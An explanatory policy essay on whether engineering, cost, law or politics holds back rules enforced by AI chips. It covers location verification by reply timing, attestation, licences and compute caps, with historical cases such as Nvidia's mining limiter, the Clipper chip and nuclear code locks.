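# Rules enforced by AI chips: whether the main obstacle is engineering, cost, law or politics

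## How a chip could enforce a rule

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a computer chip, its low-level software or its enclosure that reports on or limits the chip's use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, which has a mechanism that prevents anyone from installing unauthorised applications. Researchers and legislators now propose comparable functions for the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These might let a government find out where an exported chip is, or keep training runs below an agreed size. Some proposals need little more than a software update, while others require an extra processor in a sealed case. Few of these functions are in use, and people who have studied them disagree about whether the main reason is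 engineering, cost, law or politics.

### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, introduced in 2022. Training an AI model consists almost entirely of such arithmetic. The software feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from the target, slightly adjusts billions of numerical settings, and repeats.

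Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of chips working together. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses, and they note that the computation in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. The chips must also constantly exchange intermediate results over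 very fast links, so developers pack them together in large buildings that use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC of Taiwan does the manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Newcomers are rare because a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on know-how that takes many years to build. Governments therefore have unusually few firms to regulate, most of them in the United States or allied countries. The side effects are also limited, because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited by O'Gara and colleagues. The concentration may not last. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that a handful of suppliers may be able to build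 a rule into most of the world's AI chips for no longer than engineers need to develop the harder mechanisms and get them into wide use.

One reason to put the rule in the chip is that violations are hard to detect by other means. Inspectors under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Export officials also have no reliable way of learning who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to CNAS.

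### Firmware, keys and attestation

The techniques that would let a chip supply this information are older than the debate about AI. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, such as clock speed, memory and links to other chips. Manufacturers digitally sign it because anyone who could replace it could remove its restrictions.

A digital signature depends on two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the firmware file. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but nobody can produce a valid new one without the private key. The manufacturer fixes the public key in the chip's permanent memory. In a process called secure boot, a small piece of unalterable code checks the signature when the chip powers up, before loading the firmware, and halts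 if even one bit of the file has changed.

A chip can also hold a private key, installed at the factory, that should never leave the silicon. The key identifies the chip and makes attestation possible, which means the chip can cryptographically sign a statement about what it is or what software it has loaded. A remote computer, the verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its loaded software and signs the fingerprint together with the random number. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key on file for that chip, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Without the random number, an owner could record one valid response and replay it indefinitely. Google already verifies remotely that the chips in its data centres are free of tampering, and many video games use a similar method to catch cheats,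 as CNAS notes.

An attestation is reliable only if the key behind it stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an owner could extract the key and load it into another chip, which could then be mistaken for the original and report a false location. Even a reliable attestation identifies only the software that the chip loaded, not what the owner then did with it. To learn that, a verifier needs the approved software to keep records that the owner cannot falsify.

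O'Gara and colleagues observe that firmware or driver updates could add some mechanisms without new hardware, because recent chips already have secure boot and "trusted execution environments". These environments are sealed-off areas of a processor that protect code and data from the rest of the machine.

### Four demands on a chip

The mildest rule would require a chip to report its location. In the version that CNAS describes, servers in key regions send the chip a brief signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. This can confirm that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact location. Some form of location reporting is already entering commercial use. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require cloud providers outside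 the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Proving what a chip is running is harder. A verifier wants trustworthy evidence of how much computation a training run used, what data it used and how many chips were connected. O'Gara and colleagues also imagine an outside auditor using such a mechanism to test a model without seeing its weights, the numerical settings that developers keep secret. Governments have nothing like this today. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training used more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and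 the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures. External measurements or people on site could also be used to check those figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that such methods have to infer what the chips are doing, which leaves room for evasion, whereas a mechanism on the chip has direct access to the code and data.

A chip could also be designed to run only with permission. The usual design is an offline licence, a signed file that allows a set amount of use. The chip checks the signature itself, so it needs no permanent internet connection. A meter counts down as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner loads a new licence. A regulator could disable a smuggled chip by declining to renew its licence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry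 Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

The most ambitious proposals have the chip enforce a complex rule by itself. With a licence, a person decides and the chip checks a signature, but to enforce a rule such as "no training run above 10^26 operations unless the developer has completed certain safety tests", the hardware has to classify the computation. It must distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, add up the work of many thousands of chips without counting any of it twice, and stop them all at the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor", locked in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, whose firmware could contain such rules. The research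 organisation RAND has studied a cruder substitute, a "fixed set" design that restricts the network connections between chips so that nobody can assemble them into a large cluster. This is much easier to build because the hardware doesn't have to work out what anyone is computing.

Location reports and proofs of workload only give officials information. A chip that accurately reports its presence in the wrong country keeps computing until an official reads the report and somebody acts on it. Licences and built-in rules restrict the chip directly, slowing or stopping it whether or not anyone is watching. The consequences of failure therefore differ. If an owner blocks a location report, its absence alerts officials, who can send an inspector. A forged report is more dangerous because it gives them no reason to look. An owner who defeats a licence check can keep using the chip, perhaps without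 anyone finding out. For an honest owner, a wrong location reading leads to an awkward inquiry, but a faulty licence check could shut down a lawful data centre.

The same technology can be used either to provide information or to restrict what a chip does. A regulator could use location verification purely for information, or the manufacturer could tie it to a lock that disables chips in prohibited places, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Similarly, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions offline licences that would let an outside party see how much the chips are used but not veto that use. The name of a mechanism therefore doesn't show how much it demands of the chip, because that depends on what happens when the check fails.

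### Export controls and safety rules

Much of the debate conflates two reasons for wanting chips that enforce rules. One is to enforce export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, aiming to keep them away from particular places and owners. The difficulty is diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A periodic location check might well have exposed that scheme. Cases like this are behind the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require safeguards against diversion for exported AI chips.

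Even within export enforcement, location is only part of the problem. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass any location check because they have not moved.

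The other reason is to enforce safety rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a requirement to test a model before training continues. These rules apply to lawful owners as well as smugglers. An American company with 100,000 legally bought chips at a published address would satisfy every export rule but could still break a limit on training. A regulator would need proof of the workload to catch the violation, and a licence or a built-in rule to stop it automatically. The likely opponent would also be one of the world's largest technology firms or, under a treaty, a government with its own chip laboratories, rather than a smuggler with a shell company.

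The two purposes overlap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government confident of what exported chips are doing would have less reason to block their sale. BIS moved in this direction in October 2023, when it invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities and indicated that it might exempt such chips from some controls. But success at one purpose is weak evidence that the other is achievable. For example, a working location check would help enforce export controls but would be very little evidence that a chip can cap a training run.

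### Three positions

Some supporters say the technology exists but the will is lacking. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available, and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to working prototypes on H100s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the mechanisms that Congress would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CCIA and other trade associations want technical experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to evaluate the mechanisms with industry before any new law requires them.

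That disagreement is mostly about tracking. A third group largely accepts that simple tracking is ready, or nearly so, but doubts that the other mechanisms are. Ansari rates software location checks as achievable in the near term but says computation meters, off-switches and hardware licences still need research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers on-chip checks the most revealing kind but finds that they face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

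## Four kinds of obstacle and how to tell them apart

People who call a chip rule "infeasible" may mean that engineers cannot build it, that nobody will pay for it, that no agency could run it, or that no legislature would order it. Each obstacle calls for a different remedy, but people on both sides of the debate often present one kind of obstacle as another.

A technical obstacle exists when no known design can reach the required assurance level in the time allowed. The assurance level is the strength of the adversary that the mechanism must withstand, from a smuggler up to a state with the chip in its own laboratory. Only research, more time or a weaker requirement can remove the obstacle. Meters that count a chip's operations face a technical obstacle because, as Ansari notes, they still lack a working prototype.

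An obstacle is economic when a design is available but those who must pay for it would be worse off. Their loss can be much larger than the engineering cost. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, American chipmakers worry less about the cost of adding a mechanism than about customers coming to see their chips as tools of American regulation. Compensation or a rule that binds every competitor equally could remove such an obstacle.

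A regulatory obstacle exists when no agency has the legal power, staff or data to run the mechanism. An accurate location report is useful only if someone knows where the chip should be and has the authority to act. CSIS doubts that BIS, the American export-control agency, has the scale, tools and reach to track chips through global supply chains.

An obstacle is political when those who could order the mechanism do not want to, or when others block them. Ansari considers this the main objection to switching chips off remotely, because many states would refuse to give a foreign government that power over their infrastructure.

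Economic and political obstacles are easy to confuse. If a chipmaker lobbies against a bill because it fears losing sales, and the bill fails, the expected loss is economic but the failed vote is political. One way to separate them is to ask whether the opposition would disappear if the company were fully compensated. If it would, the cause was economic. If privacy groups and foreign governments would still object, there is a political obstacle separate from the company's losses. Similarly, an agency's lack of staff is a regulatory obstacle if legislators would pay for more staff when asked, and a political one if they would refuse because they dislike the rule.

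Interests also affect how people describe an obstacle. A manufacturer may prefer to say that a mechanism cannot work, since that sounds better than saying it would hurt sales. A campaigner may prefer to describe an unsolved engineering problem as a lack of political will.

### What "technically feasible" leaves out

The claim that location verification is technically feasible is too incomplete to be true or false unless it specifies the mechanism, the adversary, the assurance level, the deadline and the installed base.

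"Location verification" includes the near-term software checks and strongly tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the hardware. Ansari says the hardware mechanisms still need research.

The adversary is whoever will try to defeat the mechanism. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting, well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries, and states with laboratories for taking chips apart. A tool may be ready for use against only some of these adversaries. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power consumption and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

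A government can choose the assurance level but not the adversary. It may know that a hostile state could open a chip and still require protection only against smugglers. It can also choose what counts as success. Ansari argues that cheating should be more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, while for states it is enough that an attack leaves evidence.

The deadline can rule out whole classes of design. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act allowed 180 days for location verification to begin. CSIS notes that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years, so only a method that worked through software could have met that deadline. For on-chip meters, Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years for development, and that sufficiently wide deployment would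 take another four years. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, too late for a treaty that took effect in 2029.

A new requirement doesn't affect the installed base, the stock of chips already sold, unless an update can add the mechanism to them. How much this matters depends on how fast the stock grows. If it doubled every year and nobody retired any chips, the chips sold before the requirement would make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three. But there would still be just as many of them, and a developer might need only a small fraction of them for a large training run.

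People can check a claim once it includes all five details. One example is "Within a year, a software update can make H100s already abroad answer location checks well enough to expose a smuggler who has not tampered with them." Another is "By 2030, every new leading chip can count its own operations reliably, even in the hands of a hostile government." A person could reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

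### Finding the main obstacle

Several obstacles are usually present at once, and listing them doesn't show which to address first. Development economists face the same problem with poor countries, which can have high taxes, bad roads, weak courts and scarce credit at the same time. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments to look for the most binding constraint, the one whose relief would do most for growth, because they have limited political capital and would waste it by pursuing a long list of reforms.

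Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador illustrates the method. Both countries grew slowly and saved and invested little in the 1990s, but more saving would have helped only Brazil. The shortage of savings there showed up in the overnight interest rate, which was above 30 per cent after inflation in 1998. Brazilians evidently wanted to invest more than they could finance. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When emigrants sent home more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. El Salvador needed more investments worth making.

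The paper also gives a formal version. The effect on welfare of a small change in one distortion, such as a tax, is

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the welfare of the average person, τⱼ is the size of distortion j, and λⱼ is the direct gain from reducing it slightly. The symbols μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the values that society and private actors place on a little more of activity i, so the sum measures the side effects on every other distorted activity, which can cancel the direct gain. For example, if a tariff protects a finished product, cutting the tariff on an industrial input used to make it encourages firms to produce even more of something the country already overproduces.

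Governments can rarely calculate these side effects, so Hausmann and colleagues recommend reducing the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing hardly matters in a country where nobody wants to invest.

For AI chips, the outcome is the use of a particular mechanism, and the obstacles take the place of the distortions. The main obstacle is then the one whose removal, with the others unchanged, would do most to bring the mechanism into use. The comparison is loose, because nobody has estimated any λs for chip rules and the equation describes a small easing, whereas partly removing a legal obstacle may achieve nothing. But it helps to show that the hardest engineering problem need not be the main obstacle, since a perfect tamper-proof enclosure would change little if no government were willing to require it.

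The main obstacle can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew rapidly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues take this as a sign that its weak institutions became a tighter constraint as the economy grew. Weak institutions could likewise become the main obstacle after a law on location reports, if the reports went to an agency with nobody to investigate them.

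*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists four signs that a constraint is the main obstacle, taken from work by Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner: people would pay a lot to have it eased, changes in it produce large changes in the outcome, people go to some trouble to get around it, and those who depend on it least are the most likely to thrive. The second sign is the easiest to apply to chips. If location checks are held back mainly because no law requires them, a credible threat of legislation should quickly lead to working products. If the main obstacle is engineering, the same threat should lead to missed deadlines.

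Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, adds that the exercise exposes the assumptions behind rival recommendations. People who want a mandate now must assume that engineers could meet it, while those who want years of research first must assume that engineers could not, or at least not safely.

### Obstacles that replace or sustain one another

The method works best when each obstacle can be judged separately. In chip enforcement that is often impossible, partly because overcoming one obstacle can remove the need to overcome another. If inspectors may enter a data centre and examine a random sample of chips, engineers don't have to make the chips impossible to alter, as long as tampering leaves a visible trace. If an owner has altered 5 per cent of a large stock of chips, an inspector who examines 60 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, because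 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. If the owner has altered only 1 per cent, the inspector needs to examine about 300 for the same chance.

Ansari favours this approach and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for evidence of tampering. Ansari rates physical inspection as already possible, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Relying on it makes the engineering easier but requires a government to admit the inspectors and an agency to employ them, so part of the technical obstacle becomes a regulatory and political one. Combining moderately secure chips with occasional inspections may still be the cheapest option. This fits a point Lippolis cites from the economist Rodriguez, who asked why a reformer should remove one constraint completely when halving two might do as well.

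Obstacles can also keep one another in place. A chipmaker has little reason to fund a design that no law requires and few customers want, and legislators are reluctant to require a design that nobody has proved. If a mechanism needs both a proven design and a law, removing one obstacle achieves nothing until the other is removed too, so the definition of the main obstacle cannot pick between them. Growth diagnostics has the same weakness. Lippolis reports Aghion and Durlauf's objection that it cannot deal with cases where supply and demand are both missing.

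In such cases it makes more sense to assume that progress on one obstacle can reduce the others. A convincing prototype might persuade legislators to act, and a law with a distant deadline might persuade firms to build a prototype. It is then useful to compare possible first steps by how much each costs and how likely it is to prompt the next. As CSIS describes it, the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act required location verification first and told the Departments of Commerce and Defense to assess stronger mechanisms, which could become mandatory within two years if the assessment was favourable. Public research money is another possible first step, because it can pay for a prototype before there is a law or a buyer.

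Three older hardware locks have outcomes that are no longer in doubt, which makes them useful for trying out the definitions.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with video gamers for Nvidia's graphics cards. The miners earned money by using the cards to repeat a calculation called hashing as fast as possible. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, and that miners could buy a separate line of processors instead. An Nvidia spokesman quoted by TechPowerUp said that a "secure handshake" between the software, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

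According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, Nvidia admitted in March 2021 that a test version of its own software had accidentally disabled the card's mining limit in some configurations, and it restored the limit in a later release. That May, Nvidia extended the limit to three more models. Wuebbling told buyers in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change applied only to newly made cards, so cards already in use were unaffected.

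Independent programmers gradually recovered up to 70 per cent of full mining speed on the cards with the limiter. In May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on almost every affected model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. In the outlet's test, one card went from 77 million hashes a second to about 108 million. The software did not work on two models with a newer version of the limiter.

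The deciding obstacle here was technical. Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the software, wanted the limit, and had another product to sell to the customers it was restricting. It needed no law and no foreign government's consent, and more political will would not have saved the lock. The lock took about fifteen months to defeat completely, which might have been long enough for a temporary shortage. Falling demand helped gamers more than the lock did. Card prices were already dropping when the lock broke, and in September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* recounts. Nvidia's later software reportedly stopped applying the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*.

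AI chips should be easier to control in some respects than the gaming chips on which Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia's gaming customers were numerous and mostly anonymous, and those who used the unlocking software risked very little. A company with 100,000 AI chips has a known address, a continuing relationship with its supplier and a lot to lose from prosecution. The mining limit also ran entirely on the owner's machine, with no outside verifier to notice when it stopped working.

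In other respects, a cap on AI training would be harder to enforce. Nvidia had to recognise one fixed, published calculation, while enforcing a cap would mean recognising a kind of work that developers constantly change. Defeating the cap could also be far more profitable than defeating Nvidia's limit on mining. At May 2022 prices, a miner earned about $3.50 a day from one of the better cards.

### The Clipper chip

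In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies that would release their halves when the police had legal authority. Use of the chip was voluntary, but officials planned to buy so many devices that the rest of the market would adopt it too.

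*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on the Clipper proposal and received 320, of which two were positive. In a March 1994 poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. In mid-1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the chip's strong encryption while making the call unreadable to the government, a discovery the paper calls "the final death blow". EFF, a digital-rights group that had campaigned against Clipper, says the proposal was dead by 1996.

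The government played down the flaw. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said the designers had known a user could defeat police access, and had accepted this because doing so would take substantial time and trouble. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would more likely buy a different device.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, also doubt that the flaw was decisive. They interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including a co-chair of President Clinton's committee on encryption and a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had developed the chip's encryption. Most gave the greatest weight to the technology industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products if the US government held the keys, but one, a former NSA technical director, gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about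 privacy. Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical criticism had at most a minor effect, partly because the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997, three years after Blaze's discovery. That year the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it. The interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and many had a reputation to defend over their part in them.

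The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kehl and colleagues explain the end of the chip, while Jarvis and Martin explain the end of the policy, which outlived the chip in software form. The technical flaw also did some political damage. An administration source told Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine (1994) that the NSA "lost a lot of ground and credibility" when news of the flaw came out.

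The political obstacle decided the policy's outcome. If engineers had corrected the flaw in 1994, criminals could still have used other products and foreign customers would still have objected. If foreign customers and governments had accepted key escrow, the main argument against it would have disappeared, and the government could have ordered a better chip. The main source of the political obstacle was a forecast of economic loss. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim.

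CSIS finds the parallels between Clipper and the Chip Security Act "striking", since both would put an American government function into a product that foreigners buy. The largest difference is the supply of substitutes. Jarvis and Martin cite a June 1993 industry survey that found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, and people could also copy encryption software for free. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives. Clipper also gave the government a way into private conversations, whereas a location check reveals only where the equipment is. The privacy objection would be more serious for a mechanism that examined what the chip was computing.

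### Code locks on nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the code from arming them. The first locks went on weapons in Europe. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases there in 1960 found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO forces. Later locks disable the weapon after a few wrong codes.

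No one is publicly known to have defeated such a lock and used the weapon. This is only weak evidence that the locks are technically strong, because fences, guards and inventories have kept almost everyone from trying.

Political will decided which weapons got locks. The weapons laboratories had workable designs by the early 1960s, the government could pay for them, and the military already had a chain of command to manage the codes. But some commanders feared that a lock or a missing code would stop a weapon from working in war, and the Navy kept its submarine missiles without comparable locks for decades. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force has denied. If Blair was right, the lock was useless for years because the people in charge of it did not want it.

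The United States owns its nuclear weapons, sets the codes and wants to prevent unauthorised use. The buyer of an AI chip, by contrast, would keep the chip in its own building with a lock designed to serve somebody else, and would often gain by defeating that lock. If a lock fails and will not open, a nuclear power can spare one weapon among thousands that it hopes never to use, but a data centre loses money for every hour its chips are idle. The closest parallel is the American weapons on allied bases, which the host country might have wanted to seize. American troops kept custody of those weapons, but exported AI chips have no such guards. Chip owners might still welcome some locks, such as one that made a stolen chip useless to the thief.

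## Checking where a chip is

To report its location, a chip only has to prove its identity and reply quickly.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the origin of the current proposals. It covers GPS, the obvious way to locate a chip. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but the signals may not reach inside a data centre, and a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Nearby mobile-phone masts and wifi routers can also reveal a device's position, often to within 500 metres in a city, but that method would typically need an antenna on the chip, and it relies on public networks with weak security.

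Brass and Aarne preferred to time messages between the chip and servers in known places. This method is much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware. They thought it was worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but only to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. They found several unresolved problems with using it to locate a chip that could be anywhere.

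### Timing a reply

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place. It checks a chip in four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with the private key that its manufacturer installed, and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks it against the public key on file for that chip.
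4. The landmark repeats the exchange many times and keeps the shortest time.

The challenge has to be unpredictable, or the owner could send the reply before the challenge arrived and make the chip look closer than it is. The landmark keeps the shortest response time because congestion and detours can only add delay, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be.

Suppose the chip is d kilometres away and signals travel at v kilometres per millisecond. Everything else that takes time, including detours, congestion and the signing itself, adds s milliseconds. The round trip then takes

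T = 2d/v + s

The landmark measures T but doesn't know s. Since s cannot be negative,

d = v(T − s)/2 ≤ vT/2

The distance to the chip is at most the signal's speed multiplied by half the time it takes to reach the chip and return. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows about 100 kilometres of distance. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip, whatever equipment is used.

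Halving the round-trip time is easy to forget. An online exercise called *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* multiplies the whole time by the signal speed, which gives the distance there and back. Its measurements still illustrate how large s can be. In its tests from British Columbia in September 2024, Amazon's cloud replied several times faster than Microsoft's.

Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign, counting that time as travel time makes the distance limit 500 kilometres looser in fibre. Subtracting it is safe only if nobody can sign faster. If 5 milliseconds were subtracted, an owner who had copied the key to a computer that signs in 1 millisecond could make the chip look 400 kilometres closer.

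### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. Mainland China is about 2,200 kilometres from Singapore at its closest point.

| Fastest reply | Farthest the chip can be, in fibre | Farthest at the speed of light | Could it be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
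| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A regulator who assumes that signals travel through ordinary fibre would accept any reply that takes less than 22 milliseconds. A more cautious one would accept only replies that take less than about 15 milliseconds, because the owner might have a microwave link or a hollow-core fibre, both of which carry signals at close to the speed of light. Both regulators would accept a reply in 8 milliseconds, but only the first would accept one in 18.

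A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, on a very good connection, or from one in Kuala Lumpur, only 300 kilometres away, on a bad one. Officials could try again from a closer landmark or send an inspector, but they could not treat the slow reply as evidence of smuggling.

The check therefore reveals little about an honest owner. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the intended buyer. They don't see any of the data the chip is processing.

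The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 135 kilometres from China, so a reply would have to reach a landmark in the same city within about 1.3 milliseconds, even assuming ordinary fibre. Signing the reply and a few detours along the route could easily take longer than that. Moving the landmark doesn't help, because the delay a check can tolerate is never more than the time a signal would need to travel from the chip to the border and back. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 kilometres from China, that limit is about 20 milliseconds.

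### Late replies, copied keys and silence

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. If a smuggler in Shenzhen wanted a chip to appear to be in Singapore, delaying the reply would make it look farther away. Delay could help an owner hide that a chip is near a landmark, perhaps to conceal a data centre from treaty inspectors.

Delay causes more trouble when officials want to know exactly where a chip is. Software can estimate a position by assuming typical delays to several landmarks, but an owner can shift the estimate by slowing the replies to some of them. If the software instead draws a circle around each landmark at the chip's maximum possible distance, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Extra delay makes that area larger but never excludes the chip's true location. It is therefore much easier to show that a chip is outside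 China than to find one that has disappeared.

IAPS describes another trick, which uses private "dark fibre" cables. These avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so replies arrive sooner than expected. If engineers see that replies from Guangzhou to Singapore normally take 45 milliseconds, they might decide to accept anything under 35. An owner in Guangzhou with a direct private cable could in principle reply in about 26 and pass. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre would reject that reply, along with any other over 22 milliseconds. But the stricter limit would also reject more lawful chips with slow connections, giving officials more cases to check.

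All of this assumes that nobody has copied the chip's private key. A small computer in Singapore with a copied key could answer every challenge in a millisecond or two while the chip worked in Shenzhen. But each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to extract 2,400 keys. That is a serious deterrent if each extraction takes days in a laboratory, but not if a design flaw lets one program copy them all.

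In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. In small tests, their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of previously seen chips. A working system would have to distinguish many thousands of chips of the same model, even after years of wear, so the method is promising but not yet a replacement for keys.

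Most smugglers would not need to extract anything, because they could keep the chips off the internet. Chips training a model need very fast links to one another but no connection to the outside world. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond either. The check would therefore rarely show that a smuggled chip was in China. Officials would see only that a chip had stopped responding or had never responded.

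A chip's failure to answer a location check is useful evidence only if somebody keeps a register of who has each chip and where it should be, as Brass and Aarne recommended, and if most lawfully held chips do answer. In the first months of a new system, many honest owners would not yet have installed the software, so a silent chip would hardly stand out.

Once most owners had joined, a chip's silence could be useful evidence of smuggling. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, all now silent. If 2 per cent of the other 99,000 are also silent, for ordinary reasons such as repairs, officials have 2,980 silent chips to investigate, about a third of them smuggled. Among chips picked at random, only one in a hundred would be smuggled. These figures are invented, but they show how a check could make inspections more than thirty times as productive without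 ever locating a smuggled chip.

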